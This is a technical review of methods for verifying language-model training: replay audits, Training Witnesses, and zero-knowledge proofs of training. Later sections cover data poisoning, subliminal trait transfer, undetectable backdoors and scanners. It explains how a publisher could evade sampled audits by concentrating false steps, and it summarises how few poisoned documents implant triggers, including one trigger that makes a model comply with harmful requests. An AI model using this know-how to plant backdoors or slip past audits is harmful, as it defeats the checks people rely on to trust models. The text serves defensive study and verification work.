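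To catch a publisher with only a few false steps, the verifier has to replay a large share of the run. If there are ten false steps, a 99% chance of catching the publisher requires (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.01, where p is the fraction of the run replayed. This gives p ≈ 0.37, so the verifier would have to replay about 37% of the run. For a single false step, it would have to replay 99%.

The formula works only if the publisher can't predict which steps the verifier will choose. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) has the publisher seal its records first, then picks the steps using a public source that releases a new random number at regular intervals. *OVIG* (2026) and *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) follow the same order. This avoids the weakness in proof-of-learning, where a forger knew that the verifier would check the largest updates.

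Checking only suspicious-looking steps could save a lot of work, but it would miss false steps that look normal. Xia and colleagues divide the checks between a random sample of all the steps and a sample of those with unusual losses or update sizes. They planted false steps in 200-step fine-tuning runs on a model with seven billion parameters. The unusual group contained nine of the 15 steps with a false learning rate but only one of the 15 that the provider had skipped. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests, but it made the audit 38% slower when the skipped steps all looked normal. These comparisons favor the method, because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the planted steps to decide how many checks each audit needed. The provider also reports the losses itself, so it can report normal-looking ones.

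Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with very small networks. None of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one filled with statistics from genuine training, and they could detect the fabrication only by repeating the computation.

Storage limits complicate these checks. If Tern-7B's publisher splits its two trillion tokens into batches of four million, training takes 500,000 steps, and at roughly 100 gigabytes per full checkpoint, the publisher can't keep one for every step. Keeping one every 1,000 steps would produce 500 checkpoints totaling 50 terabytes, which is manageable. But to check a single random step, the verifier would have to start from the previous checkpoint and repeat 500 steps on average. Picking a few whole segments and repeating every step in them would be better.

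Repeating whole segments is less likely to catch false steps when they are concentrated in a few segments. If the verifier repeats five of the 500 segments, it redoes 1% of the training, which would take eight GPUs about 29 hours at the speed assumed earlier. It would catch the publisher 99% of the time if 300 false steps were in 300 different segments, but only 1% of the time if they were all in one. Checking 1% of the steps, each chosen independently, would catch the publisher 95% of the time in both cases.

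Exact replay seems to work at Tern-7B's size. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. But they were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the states they had to save and compare were much smaller than Tern-7B's would be.

### Training Witnesses: replaying steps during the run

*Training Witnesses*, by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, avoids the storage problem by repeating steps while training is still going on. The trainer's own computer does the repeating. Software that Liu and Sharma supply runs alongside the training job and writes a chain of records, one for each step:

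1. Before the step, the software records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, and hashes of the batch.
2. The job carries out the step, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The software hashes these records together with the previous one and a number unique to the run. It uses the result as a random draw, which selects the step for replay with a probability of, say, 1%.
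4. If it selects the step, it restores the earlier state, repeats the step with the training function the publisher declared at the start, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once.

The publisher has to commit to a step's result before anyone knows whether the software will repeat that step. As in the system from Guo and colleagues, the state at the end of one step must also match the state at the start of the next, which rules out unrecorded training between the two.

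The publisher might instead try to hide data inside the training function, so the software exports the function as a self-contained compiled program and measures its size. A program containing a whole dataset would be suspiciously large. But Benchmark B would probably take up less than a megabyte, and a verifier who sees only a hash and a size might not notice it.

### Fingerprinting the weights by projection

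Hashing all the weights at every step is slow. It took OPEN-1B's cluster about six seconds each time. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each matrix of weights θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q of random directions, and hash the much smaller result:

fingerprint = H( θQ )

This projection might reduce a row of 4,096 weights to 41 numbers. Many different rows give the same 41 numbers, so the fingerprint doesn't identify the weights uniquely. But Liu and Sharma prove that a cheat who alters a row must change at least 42 of its weights to keep all 41 numbers the same.

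When the software repeats a step, it compares the projection of the weights, the entire optimizer state, and one weight chosen at random. If the publisher secretly trained on different text in the ordinary way, the optimizer state would differ, and the formula above applies. A publisher that edits the weights directly could leave the optimizer state correct and choose changes that the projection misses. If it altered a tenth of the weights this way, a replay would catch it only when the random weight was among them. That reduces the chance of catching each false step from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of catching a publisher with 300 false steps from 95% to about 26%.

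### Asking whether a text was in the data

The records also let people check whether the model trained on a particular text. For each batch, the software stores a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens, where L is fixed. Anyone can hash a benchmark question the same way and search the records for it. A match shows that the question was in the training data. If there is no match and the records are accurate, no passage of L tokens from the question was in the data.

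This is better than a Merkle tree of documents because it finds a question buried in a long web page and ties the result to the batches the training job used. It doesn't catch a paraphrase or a translation. It also lets anyone who can guess a passage find out whether D contains it, which a publisher with confidential data may not like.

### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma split the largest of their test models, with 2 billion parameters, between two H100s. With the system running, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a full training run, and used far fewer GPUs than Tern-7B would need. Splitting a model between GPUs also makes the system's overhead look smaller, because it can do some of its copying while the GPUs wait for one another.

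With 1% of steps checked, the system almost always caught data attacks at the scale other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model. It worked about equally well whether the attack replaced some of the declared text, added to it, or left some out. The method from Choi and colleagues, which Liu and Sharma ran for comparison, mostly missed the additions.

They also attacked the projection. They took a model with 100 million parameters and tried to change its behaviour on some chosen passages while keeping its fingerprint and its behaviour on ordinary training text the same. In one version they allowed only changes that the projection shouldn't be able to detect. The check still flagged every attempt they reported, and trying harder to preserve the fingerprint left less room to change the behaviour. This is encouraging but slightly odd. In exact arithmetic, changes of that kind would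 leave the fingerprint untouched, so it was presumably rounding errors that gave them away. A more patient attacker might find a way to control the rounding. (If the publisher changes the model after training has finished, there is a simpler safeguard, because the records also contain an ordinary hash of each released checkpoint.)

### The program that the publisher must not crack

The software runs on a machine the publisher controls, so users have to trust that the publisher hasn't tampered with it. Liu and Sharma ship the signing component as an obfuscated program, scrambled so that whoever runs it can't easily extract its keys or change what it does. They assume that the publisher can't forge the program's behaviour, copy out its code, or modify it without breaking the chain of records. Other parts of the system share a Python process with the publisher's code, and Liu and Sharma call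 their protection of those parts best-effort.

They told an AI agent running Kimi K3 to reverse-engineer the software and produce a valid but false record, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They say they haven't had a professional security audit and don't claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. Eight hours is a weak test, because a publisher with a lot of money at stake in its benchmark scores could put several engineers and much stronger models on the problem for months. Companies have used similar obfuscation to protect games and films from copying, and people regularly crack it.

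Liu and Sharma's formal proof assumes a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which would prove cryptographically that the signing software ran correctly. They replaced the virtual machine with the obfuscated program to make the system fast enough to use, so the overheads above are for the version with the weaker guarantee.

A publisher could also cheat, wait to see whether the software catches it, and start again if it does. To prevent this, the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure. That could be a problem for Tern-7B, since training jobs that last for weeks often crash for innocent reasons. Liu and Sharma add that retrying would be impractical, because with 1% of steps checked, a cheating publisher would need about 100 full training runs before one passed. That estimate is too high for small cheats. The expected number of runs with k false steps is 1/0.99ᵏ,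 or about 20 when k is 300, and a publisher with a single false step would succeed on its first attempt 99% of the time.

### A publisher that concentrates its cheating

In their data attacks, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly through the training run. A publisher trying to avoid detection would do better to concentrate it in as few steps as possible. All 1,000 questions in benchmark B total about 100,000 tokens, a fortieth of one Tern-7B batch, so the publisher could train on the whole benchmark in a single false step and have a 1% chance of getting caught.

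Seeing the questions once might not raise the model's score by much. If the publisher repeats them in ten steps, the risk of being caught rises to 9.6%, which it may still accept. The chance of catching a backdoor also depends on how many steps contain the poisoned documents. If the publisher spreads 250 of them over 250 steps, the verifier catches it 92% of the time, but if it puts them all in one batch, the chance falls to 1%. The documents may not work as well in a single batch, though.

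Replaying 37% of the steps would very likely catch at least one of ten false ones, but few publishers would agree to pay for that. The verifier could concentrate its checks on the steps where cheating would help most. Because models gradually forget what they have seen, a publisher that wants a high score on B has a reason to train on it late. Repeating every step in the last 1% of the run, plus a random 1% of the rest, would take only about 2% of the original computation. However, Choi and colleagues found that models also memorize less near the end, when each step changes the weights by smaller amounts. The best time to cheat might therefore be somewhat earlier, and a publisher that knows which steps the verifier will concentrate on can avoid cheating there.

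### What this means for claims 3 and 4

Replay checks can provide strong evidence that the publisher trained Tern-7B on dataset D. If the publisher left out D's documents in 1% of the steps, 5,000 steps would be false, and a verifier who independently checked 1% of all steps would be practically certain to find one. The verifier can also tie the recorded batches to D by checking that their documents are in the Merkle tree the publisher committed to before training.

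The evidence for claim 4 is much weaker. The checks can show that the publisher didn't add a large amount of other data, but training on B takes only a handful of steps, so the checks could miss it. A buyer who worries about B should probably treat a passed check as a modest reason to believe the score, and also test the model on new questions.

As with secure hardware, the verifier also has to know the starting weights, which it can recompute if the publisher uses Choi and colleagues' seed. What else the verifier needs depends on the method:

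| Method | What the verifier must have | Who repeats the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The training data, code, settings and all saved checkpoints | The verifier, for suspicious segments |
| Xia and colleagues | The sealed records, plus the checkpoints and batches for the chosen steps | The auditor, with matching software and hardware |
| *OPEN-1B* | Everything, which Gensyn has made public | Volunteers, on whatever hardware they have |
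| *Training Witnesses* | The starting state, the final weights and the chain of records | The publisher's own machine |

The first three methods don't require trusting software that the publisher might have cracked, but they all require the publisher to show somebody its data. Choi and colleagues suggest that the publisher might hand over only hashes and supply the data itself on a secure cluster during the check. Without such an arrangement, a publisher that wants to keep D confidential has to either find an auditor it trusts with the data or ask its users to trust a program running on the publisher's own computers.

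## Proving a training run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let Tern-7B's publisher show that training on dataset D produced the weights while keeping D secret from everyone. It could also cover every training step, so the publisher couldn't hide even one false step, which a verifier who repeats only 1% of the steps might miss. The main obstacle is that producing such a proof can take thousands of times as much computation as the training itself.

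### What the proof asserts

The publisher first posts commitments to the dataset, the starting weights W₀ and the final weights W. The proof then asserts:

I know a D and a W₀ that match these commitments, and W = Train(W₀, D).

*Train* stands for the whole agreed procedure, including the settings and the order of the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to a method based on decision trees, lists three guarantees. An honest publisher can always produce a valid proof (completeness). Nobody can produce one without knowing data and weights that fit the statement (soundness). The proof reveals nothing about the data or weights beyond the commitments (zero knowledge). Tern-7B's final weights are public, so its publisher would need to keep only D and the intermediate weights secret.

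A buyer should check that a proof sold as "ZK" is actually zero-knowledge. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that blockchain developers often use the term for proofs that are merely short. A short proof is quick to check, but it might leak information about D.

### One gradient step

To prove a single step of training, the publisher and a verifier do the following:

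1. The publisher commits to the current weights, the optimizer state and the batch of text.
2. It runs the step. The forward pass predicts the text, the backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and the optimizer adjusts the weights. The publisher keeps the intermediate results and commits to them too.
3. It expresses the step as equations that all these numbers must satisfy, and answers random challenges about them.
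4. The verifier checks the answers against the commitments, without repeating the step or seeing the numbers.

Random challenges work because a wrong result almost always fails a random test. Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, so suppose the publisher claims that A × B = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

and a semicolon starts a new row. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 3), and calculates Br = (23, 31) and then A(Br) = (85, 193). It also calculates Cr, which is (85, 193) as well, so the claim passes. If the publisher had written 23 instead of 22, Cr would have started with 88 and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, redoing the multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million.

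That test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, requires the verifier to see the matrices. Most proof systems for large neural networks use a related method called sumcheck, which can work on hidden matrices. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, and sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* rounds of random questions, so 4,096 terms take 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only one value from an encoded form of each committed matrix, plus a proof that the value fits the commitment. The calculations use whole numbers modulo a prime of about 77 digits, so a false sum has less than one chance in 10⁷⁰ of passing.

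Some operations don't reduce neatly to sums and products. For these, the publisher shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) uses tables of 65,536 entries and splits the inputs to one function into five pieces so that they fit. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai et al., 2023) uses a special method for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The publisher commits to each number's sign and absolute value separately, and the verifier can use ordinary multiplication to check that they are consistent.

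The publisher can derive each of the verifier's challenges by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't have to be online. The publisher can then save the exchange as a file that anyone can check later.

### What the existing systems prove

In 2023, Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training, but only for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports ten minutes of proving time for a model with about 1,000 parameters, after an hour spent on commitments.

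Sun and colleagues designed their system for cases such as an AI company proving to a government agency that it trained a network as agreed. For an eight-layer network trained on batches of 64 images, their proofs took less than a second per update. The system saves work by combining similar operations from different layers and steps into one proof.

Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves training for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Liang and colleagues give its proving time as 882 seconds per step, for a 1.63-megabyte proof that takes 0.13 seconds to check. Kaizen merges the proofs for successive steps into one. Its network has about as many parameters as the one Sun and colleagues tested, yet each step took nearly 900 times as long to prove. The networks and test conditions differed, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of proving time.

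| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Full training updates on committed data | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | Full training updates, merged into one short proof | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLoRA, now called VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A whole LoRA run from public starting weights | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds |

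The two fine-tuning systems can handle language models because LoRA trains so few weights. In VeriLoRA's tests, each step used a batch of just one text. Liao and colleagues report that verification took under four seconds for every model.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the system again with texts of different lengths. For a model with seven billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens, the proof took 253 seconds, or about 11,100 times as long as the step itself. The 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds. Verification at this length took 40 to 47 seconds, much longer than Liao and colleagues reported. (Taotao Wang worked on both papers, so this isn't a fully independent test.)

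*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) folds the proofs for all steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The certificate also covers rules about the data, such as a limit on how much came from each source. This is close to what a buyer of a fine-tuned Tern-7B would want. But Xia and colleagues list the model size as not reported, so the system's apparent speed advantage over VeriLoRA may only reflect a smaller model.

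### What a longer proof would cost

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 13-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps and each step takes 250 seconds to prove. Proving the whole run would take about 29 days on one GPU. The company could save the weights from every step and prove different steps on different GPUs, so 29 GPUs might finish in a day. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proofs would cost about $1,400.

That is affordable, but it assumes one text per step. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of texts, 32 per step would cost about $44,000. Commitments could raise the cost further. If they added 554 seconds to every step, the time would rise from 29 days to 93, although the company could reuse the commitments to the unchanged weights.

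Proving a pretraining run is far from practical at these speeds. Tern-7B's two trillion tokens would fill about 977 million texts of 2,048 tokens. At 253 seconds each, the proofs would take one GPU about 7,800 years, compared with less than three GPU-years for the training itself. This estimate is probably too low because it uses the proving time for a LoRA step, and pretraining updates all the weights.

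The proofs are slow partly because GPUs are built to multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for a great many intermediate values. For one LoRA step on a seven-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

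Better hardware will help, but speeding up one part of a proof may not reduce the total time much. Xia and colleagues cite a design that made the sumcheck step nearly eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, researchers had tested only three on neural networks and none on language models.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a model's test performance instead of its training. The publisher commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the publisher proves how well the model does on them. Because the publisher can't change the weights after seeing the questions, it can't train the model on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, the researchers estimate a proving time of 131 seconds by adding up times from tests of the main operations. The proving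 time doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof doesn't cover training. This could be valuable for a model with secret weights, but a buyer who doubts Tern-7B's score on benchmark B can download the model and ask it new questions.

### Exact proofs of rounded arithmetic

Freivalds' test and sumcheck both rely on exact arithmetic. The rounding that makes repeated GPU runs differ would also usually make A(Br) slightly different from Cr, even if C was the correct rounded product, so Freivalds' test would reject an honest publisher.

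The systems in the table avoid this by converting the model to fixed-point numbers. They multiply each value by a scale and round it to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 123. The proof then covers a whole-number version of the training, which differs slightly from the computation a GPU would normally do.

The difference may not matter much for a single answer from a finished model. But small differences would accumulate over Tern-7B's 500,000 training steps, so the proved weights wouldn't match the released ones. The publisher could release the fixed-point weights instead, but they might perform worse. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations made the model 2–3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Xia and colleagues still consider it an open question whether suitable number formats preserve accuracy in training.

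Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the rounding too. They would split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and write equations for the rounding rules that GPUs follow. They estimate that each multiplication and addition would then need about 90 equations. At that rate, checking all the matrix multiplications in one training step of Llama-3.1-405B would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations, so they plan to check only a sample.

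### Whether proofs can work at frontier scale

Shavit concluded in 2023 that zero-knowledge techniques couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead at about 500,000 times the compute used for training, which for Tern-7B would be more than a million GPU-years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also objected that the publisher would have to reveal its model's architecture.

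Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept these criticisms of existing systems but think that a different design could work at frontier scale:

1. Before training, the publisher posts a hash that commits it to a private description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. An auditor picks random documents from the dataset, and the publisher proves one complete training step on them. This ties the private description to a computation that its machines can actually do.
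3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The publisher adds these roots to a public chain.
4. A device belonging to the auditor sits on the cables between machines and hashes the traffic. Without an outside witness like this, the publisher could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
5. The auditor signs the latest entry in the chain and only then reveals the random seed that selects what to check.
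6. The publisher repeats the selected operations and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the results follow the description and match both the chain and the observed traffic.

The auditor sees only a hash of the description, so most of the architecture stays private. The number of layers would still be visible from the chain.

For each matrix multiplication it checks, the auditor tests 4,605 random entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about one in 10²⁰. If only 0.01% are wrong, the auditor catches the publisher about 37% of the time. Sumcheck gives a much stronger guarantee for exact arithmetic.

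Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama-3.1-405B. Most of that comes from making the run repeatable, and computing the Merkle roots should add 0.5–1.5%. Proving a full step, with sampling, would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000. Proving a single operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or a few layers and ten of full steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million training budget.

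This doesn't really refute the estimate of 500,000 times, which is for proving the training computation. The lower figure is for keeping a record and proving a small sample of it. Even if all 10,610 checks fell on different steps, nearly nine steps in ten would go unchecked, so a publisher that trained on benchmark B in a single step would probably escape detection, as it would with random replay.

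The design is much better at catching large deviations than small ones. If a publisher used ten times the data it declared, an auditor who checked the inputs of two random steps would have a 99% chance of catching it. If the publisher used only 10% more, the auditor would need to check 49 steps for the same chance. The design is therefore more useful to a government enforcing a limit on training compute than to a buyer who wants to know whether Tern-7B trained on 1,000 particular questions.

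### A design that nobody has built

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of repeatable training on a seven-billion-parameter model, but most of their other figures are estimates. They acknowledge that their assumed proving speed, a million equations per second on each GPU, may be optimistic. They also list thirteen open problems.

They consider the riskiest problem to be proving the backward pass in the GPU's own rounded arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a complete language model, and their first target is a transformer with only a million parameters. If they hit a fundamental obstacle, they would have to redesign the protocol. Matching the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the model is also unsolved, because the software that moves data between GPUs doesn't guarantee a stable format.

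Hardware errors would complicate enforcement. Processors occasionally produce a wrong result without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run the size of Llama-3.1-405B's. An honest publisher could therefore fail an exact check, and a dishonest publisher could blame a failed check on the hardware.

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Several of the largest open-weight models work this way, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, or training spread across several data centres.

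Tern-7B is a dense model, but it might be too small for the design. The auditor's device can't detect traffic between GPUs inside one machine. If the publisher trained Tern-7B on a single machine with eight GPUs, no training traffic would cross the cables.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take three years, which would mean the middle of 2029. This looks more like a target than a forecast, given how much depends on unsolved problems.

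### What a complete proof would still assume

For now, publishers can prove training updates for networks with about ten million parameters and single LoRA steps for models with up to 13 billion. Proofs of whole LoRA runs look feasible, at least for small batches. Tern-7B's publisher could use such proofs for a fine-tuned version, but not for the original pretraining.

If a complete proof of pretraining became affordable, it would be the strongest evidence yet for claims 3 and 4. The publisher couldn't train on B between recorded steps, because every change to the weights would have to follow from D. As with the other methods, the evidence would also have to cover the starting weights.

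The publisher could still put paraphrases of B's questions into D before committing to it. If D is secret, nobody outside the company can check it for these paraphrases, stolen documents or poisoned text.

Somebody also has to check that the equations describe the right computation. Xia and colleagues found a problem of this kind in a public version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a language model produced a given answer. The code didn't tie the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights. Even if the cryptography was sound, a user would have been wrong to assume that the proof showed the answer came from the claimed weights.

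Finally, these proofs are reliable only if their cryptography is secure. VeriLoRA's commitments, like Sigstore's default signatures, aren't secure against quantum computers, and anyone who broke the commitments could prove false claims. Commitments based on hash functions are probably safer. When Xia and colleagues compared the two kinds on one block of a language model, the hash-based version took about a third less time to prove but produced a proof seven times as large. They found no hash-based system that could prove a large language model from end to end.

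## What a true record of training does not show about behaviour

Suppose Tern-7B's publisher could prove that its entire training record is true. The proof would show that the model was trained only on dataset D, using the declared code, and a zero-knowledge proof would cover all 500,000 steps. Claim 5, that the model has no backdoor, could still be false, because something in the record, such as the data or the code, could have introduced one.

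An outsider may have planted poisoned text in D before the publisher committed to D, or the publisher may have planted it. *Training Witnesses* can catch poisoned text only if the publisher left it out of its declared data. A backdoor can also come from the code. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research on architectural backdoors, which depend only on changes to the network's structure. An attacker can create one by editing the file that defines the network, and a proof of training would then cover the altered network, just as the TanStack malware had valid provenance.

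### How little poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, including repeats and some runs with more or less clean data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the team normally trained them on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

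Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase was above 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

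The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. They would make up about 0.00002% of D. Applying the result to D requires some extrapolation, because Tern-7B's two trillion tokens are nearly eight times the largest training set that Souly and colleagues tested.

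Souly and colleagues also studied how the timing of the poison matters, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, with poisoned documents making up 10% to 50% of each poisoned batch. The total number of poisoned documents mattered most, but the attack needed more of them when each poisoned batch contained a larger share. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

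This helps a verifier who replays random steps, since a publisher that concentrates undeclared poison in one batch to avoid detection may end up with a weaker backdoor. It doesn't help if the poison is in D, because every replayed step would match the record.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

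It isn't clear how much damage such an attack could do to a finished product. Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. They don't know whether more complex behaviour would need more documents, or whether these backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

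The publisher could probably filter out these documents, because few real web pages end in hundreds of random tokens. Subtler poison would be harder to find. If a filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of D's billion documents, someone would have to check a million harmless documents to find 250 poisoned ones.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Filtering also depends on harmful training data looking different from harmless data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy developed a preference for owls, although the fine-tuning data contained no mention of them.

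Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can spread in the same way. They trained a "teacher" model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a "student" on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences. Someone who read all the sequences would have found no names or French in them. Yet, averaged over three attempts, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no names.

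Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which an ordinary text dataset wouldn't include. Transfer through the numbers alone took 4.5 million sequences, and at the end of training the student used French on only 8.5% of the prompts with female names.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect is fragile. It was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of weights, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. The teacher and student also usually need the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues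 (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

These limits suggest that Tern-7B's pretraining, which changes all the weights, is at less risk than a later LoRA fine-tune. But a modified attack works across model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-3 to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, and trained other models on the rest. The preference still appeared in GPT-4.1 and in models from several other families.

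Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told another model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to find the poisoned examples. It flagged at most 5.8% of them. One example it flagged was a party shopping list that included "bin liners", presumably because the phrase is British. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the attack in most cases but didn't stop it.

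Most of these datasets contained only poisoned answers. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the *share* of poisoned data. An outsider who can place only a few hundred documents in D would therefore probably fail with this method, while a supplier of a complete fine-tuning dataset would have a much better chance.

A model can pick up another model's hidden trait without training on any text the other model wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own outputs, which another model had scored. The student could still acquire the scoring model's hidden preference, although Kim and Choi detected no transfer from scoring models built on a different base model.

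*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a possible defence, STIFLE, which identified and prevented the transfer of hidden traits without harming the student model's performance. The paper demonstrated transfer with animal preferences, so it is less clear how well STIFLE would work against backdoors.

For now, a clean filter report on D is weak evidence about claim 5 if D contains text from other models. Records of which model generated each document and which model scored any outputs would help, because a buyer could then ask whether those models were trustworthy. The training claims that Tan and colleagues list don't explicitly require these records.

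### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

If the data can't settle claim 5, examining the weights may not settle it either, because finding a backdoor that way can be infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of two-layer network in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They showed how to build a backdoored version of each that no efficient procedure can distinguish from a clean one, even with access to all the weights.

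The proofs depend on two mathematical problems being too hard to solve efficiently. One is Continuous LWE, which is related to the problems behind much of post-quantum cryptography. The other is a version of sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in only a few of the many dimensions of noisy data.

One of these constructions is a particular problem for training records because the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but tampers with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. If the publisher is allowed to choose its own starting values, the result would pass a complete proof of training. Deriving the seed from the training data, as Choi and colleagues do, would make this much harder because the publisher couldn't choose the starting weights directly.

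*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites two extensions from 2026. Choudhary and colleagues obtained a similar result for pretrained image-recognition models, including transformers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa constructed backdoors for a class of deep networks, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect these backdoors from the weights.

None of this shows that ordinary poisoning can create an undetectable backdoor in a language model. As Khilar points out, these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas somebody who poisons D has to rely on training to install the backdoor. Kaneko argued in 2026 that this is a fundamental difference, because somebody with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn through training. If a trigger is too hard to learn, poisoning can't install it.

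If Kaneko is right, an accurate training record does help with claim 5. A publisher that edits the finished weights to insert a cryptographic backdoor would break the link between the record and the released files. Other attackers would have to use the data, the code or the starting weights, and poisoning the data would leave something that an auditor could in principle find, though finding it might still take a lot of resources.

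### Searching the released weights

Finding a trigger by guessing is impractical. One of Khilar's test triggers, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Detectors therefore need a way to narrow the search.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without assumptions about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains, the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

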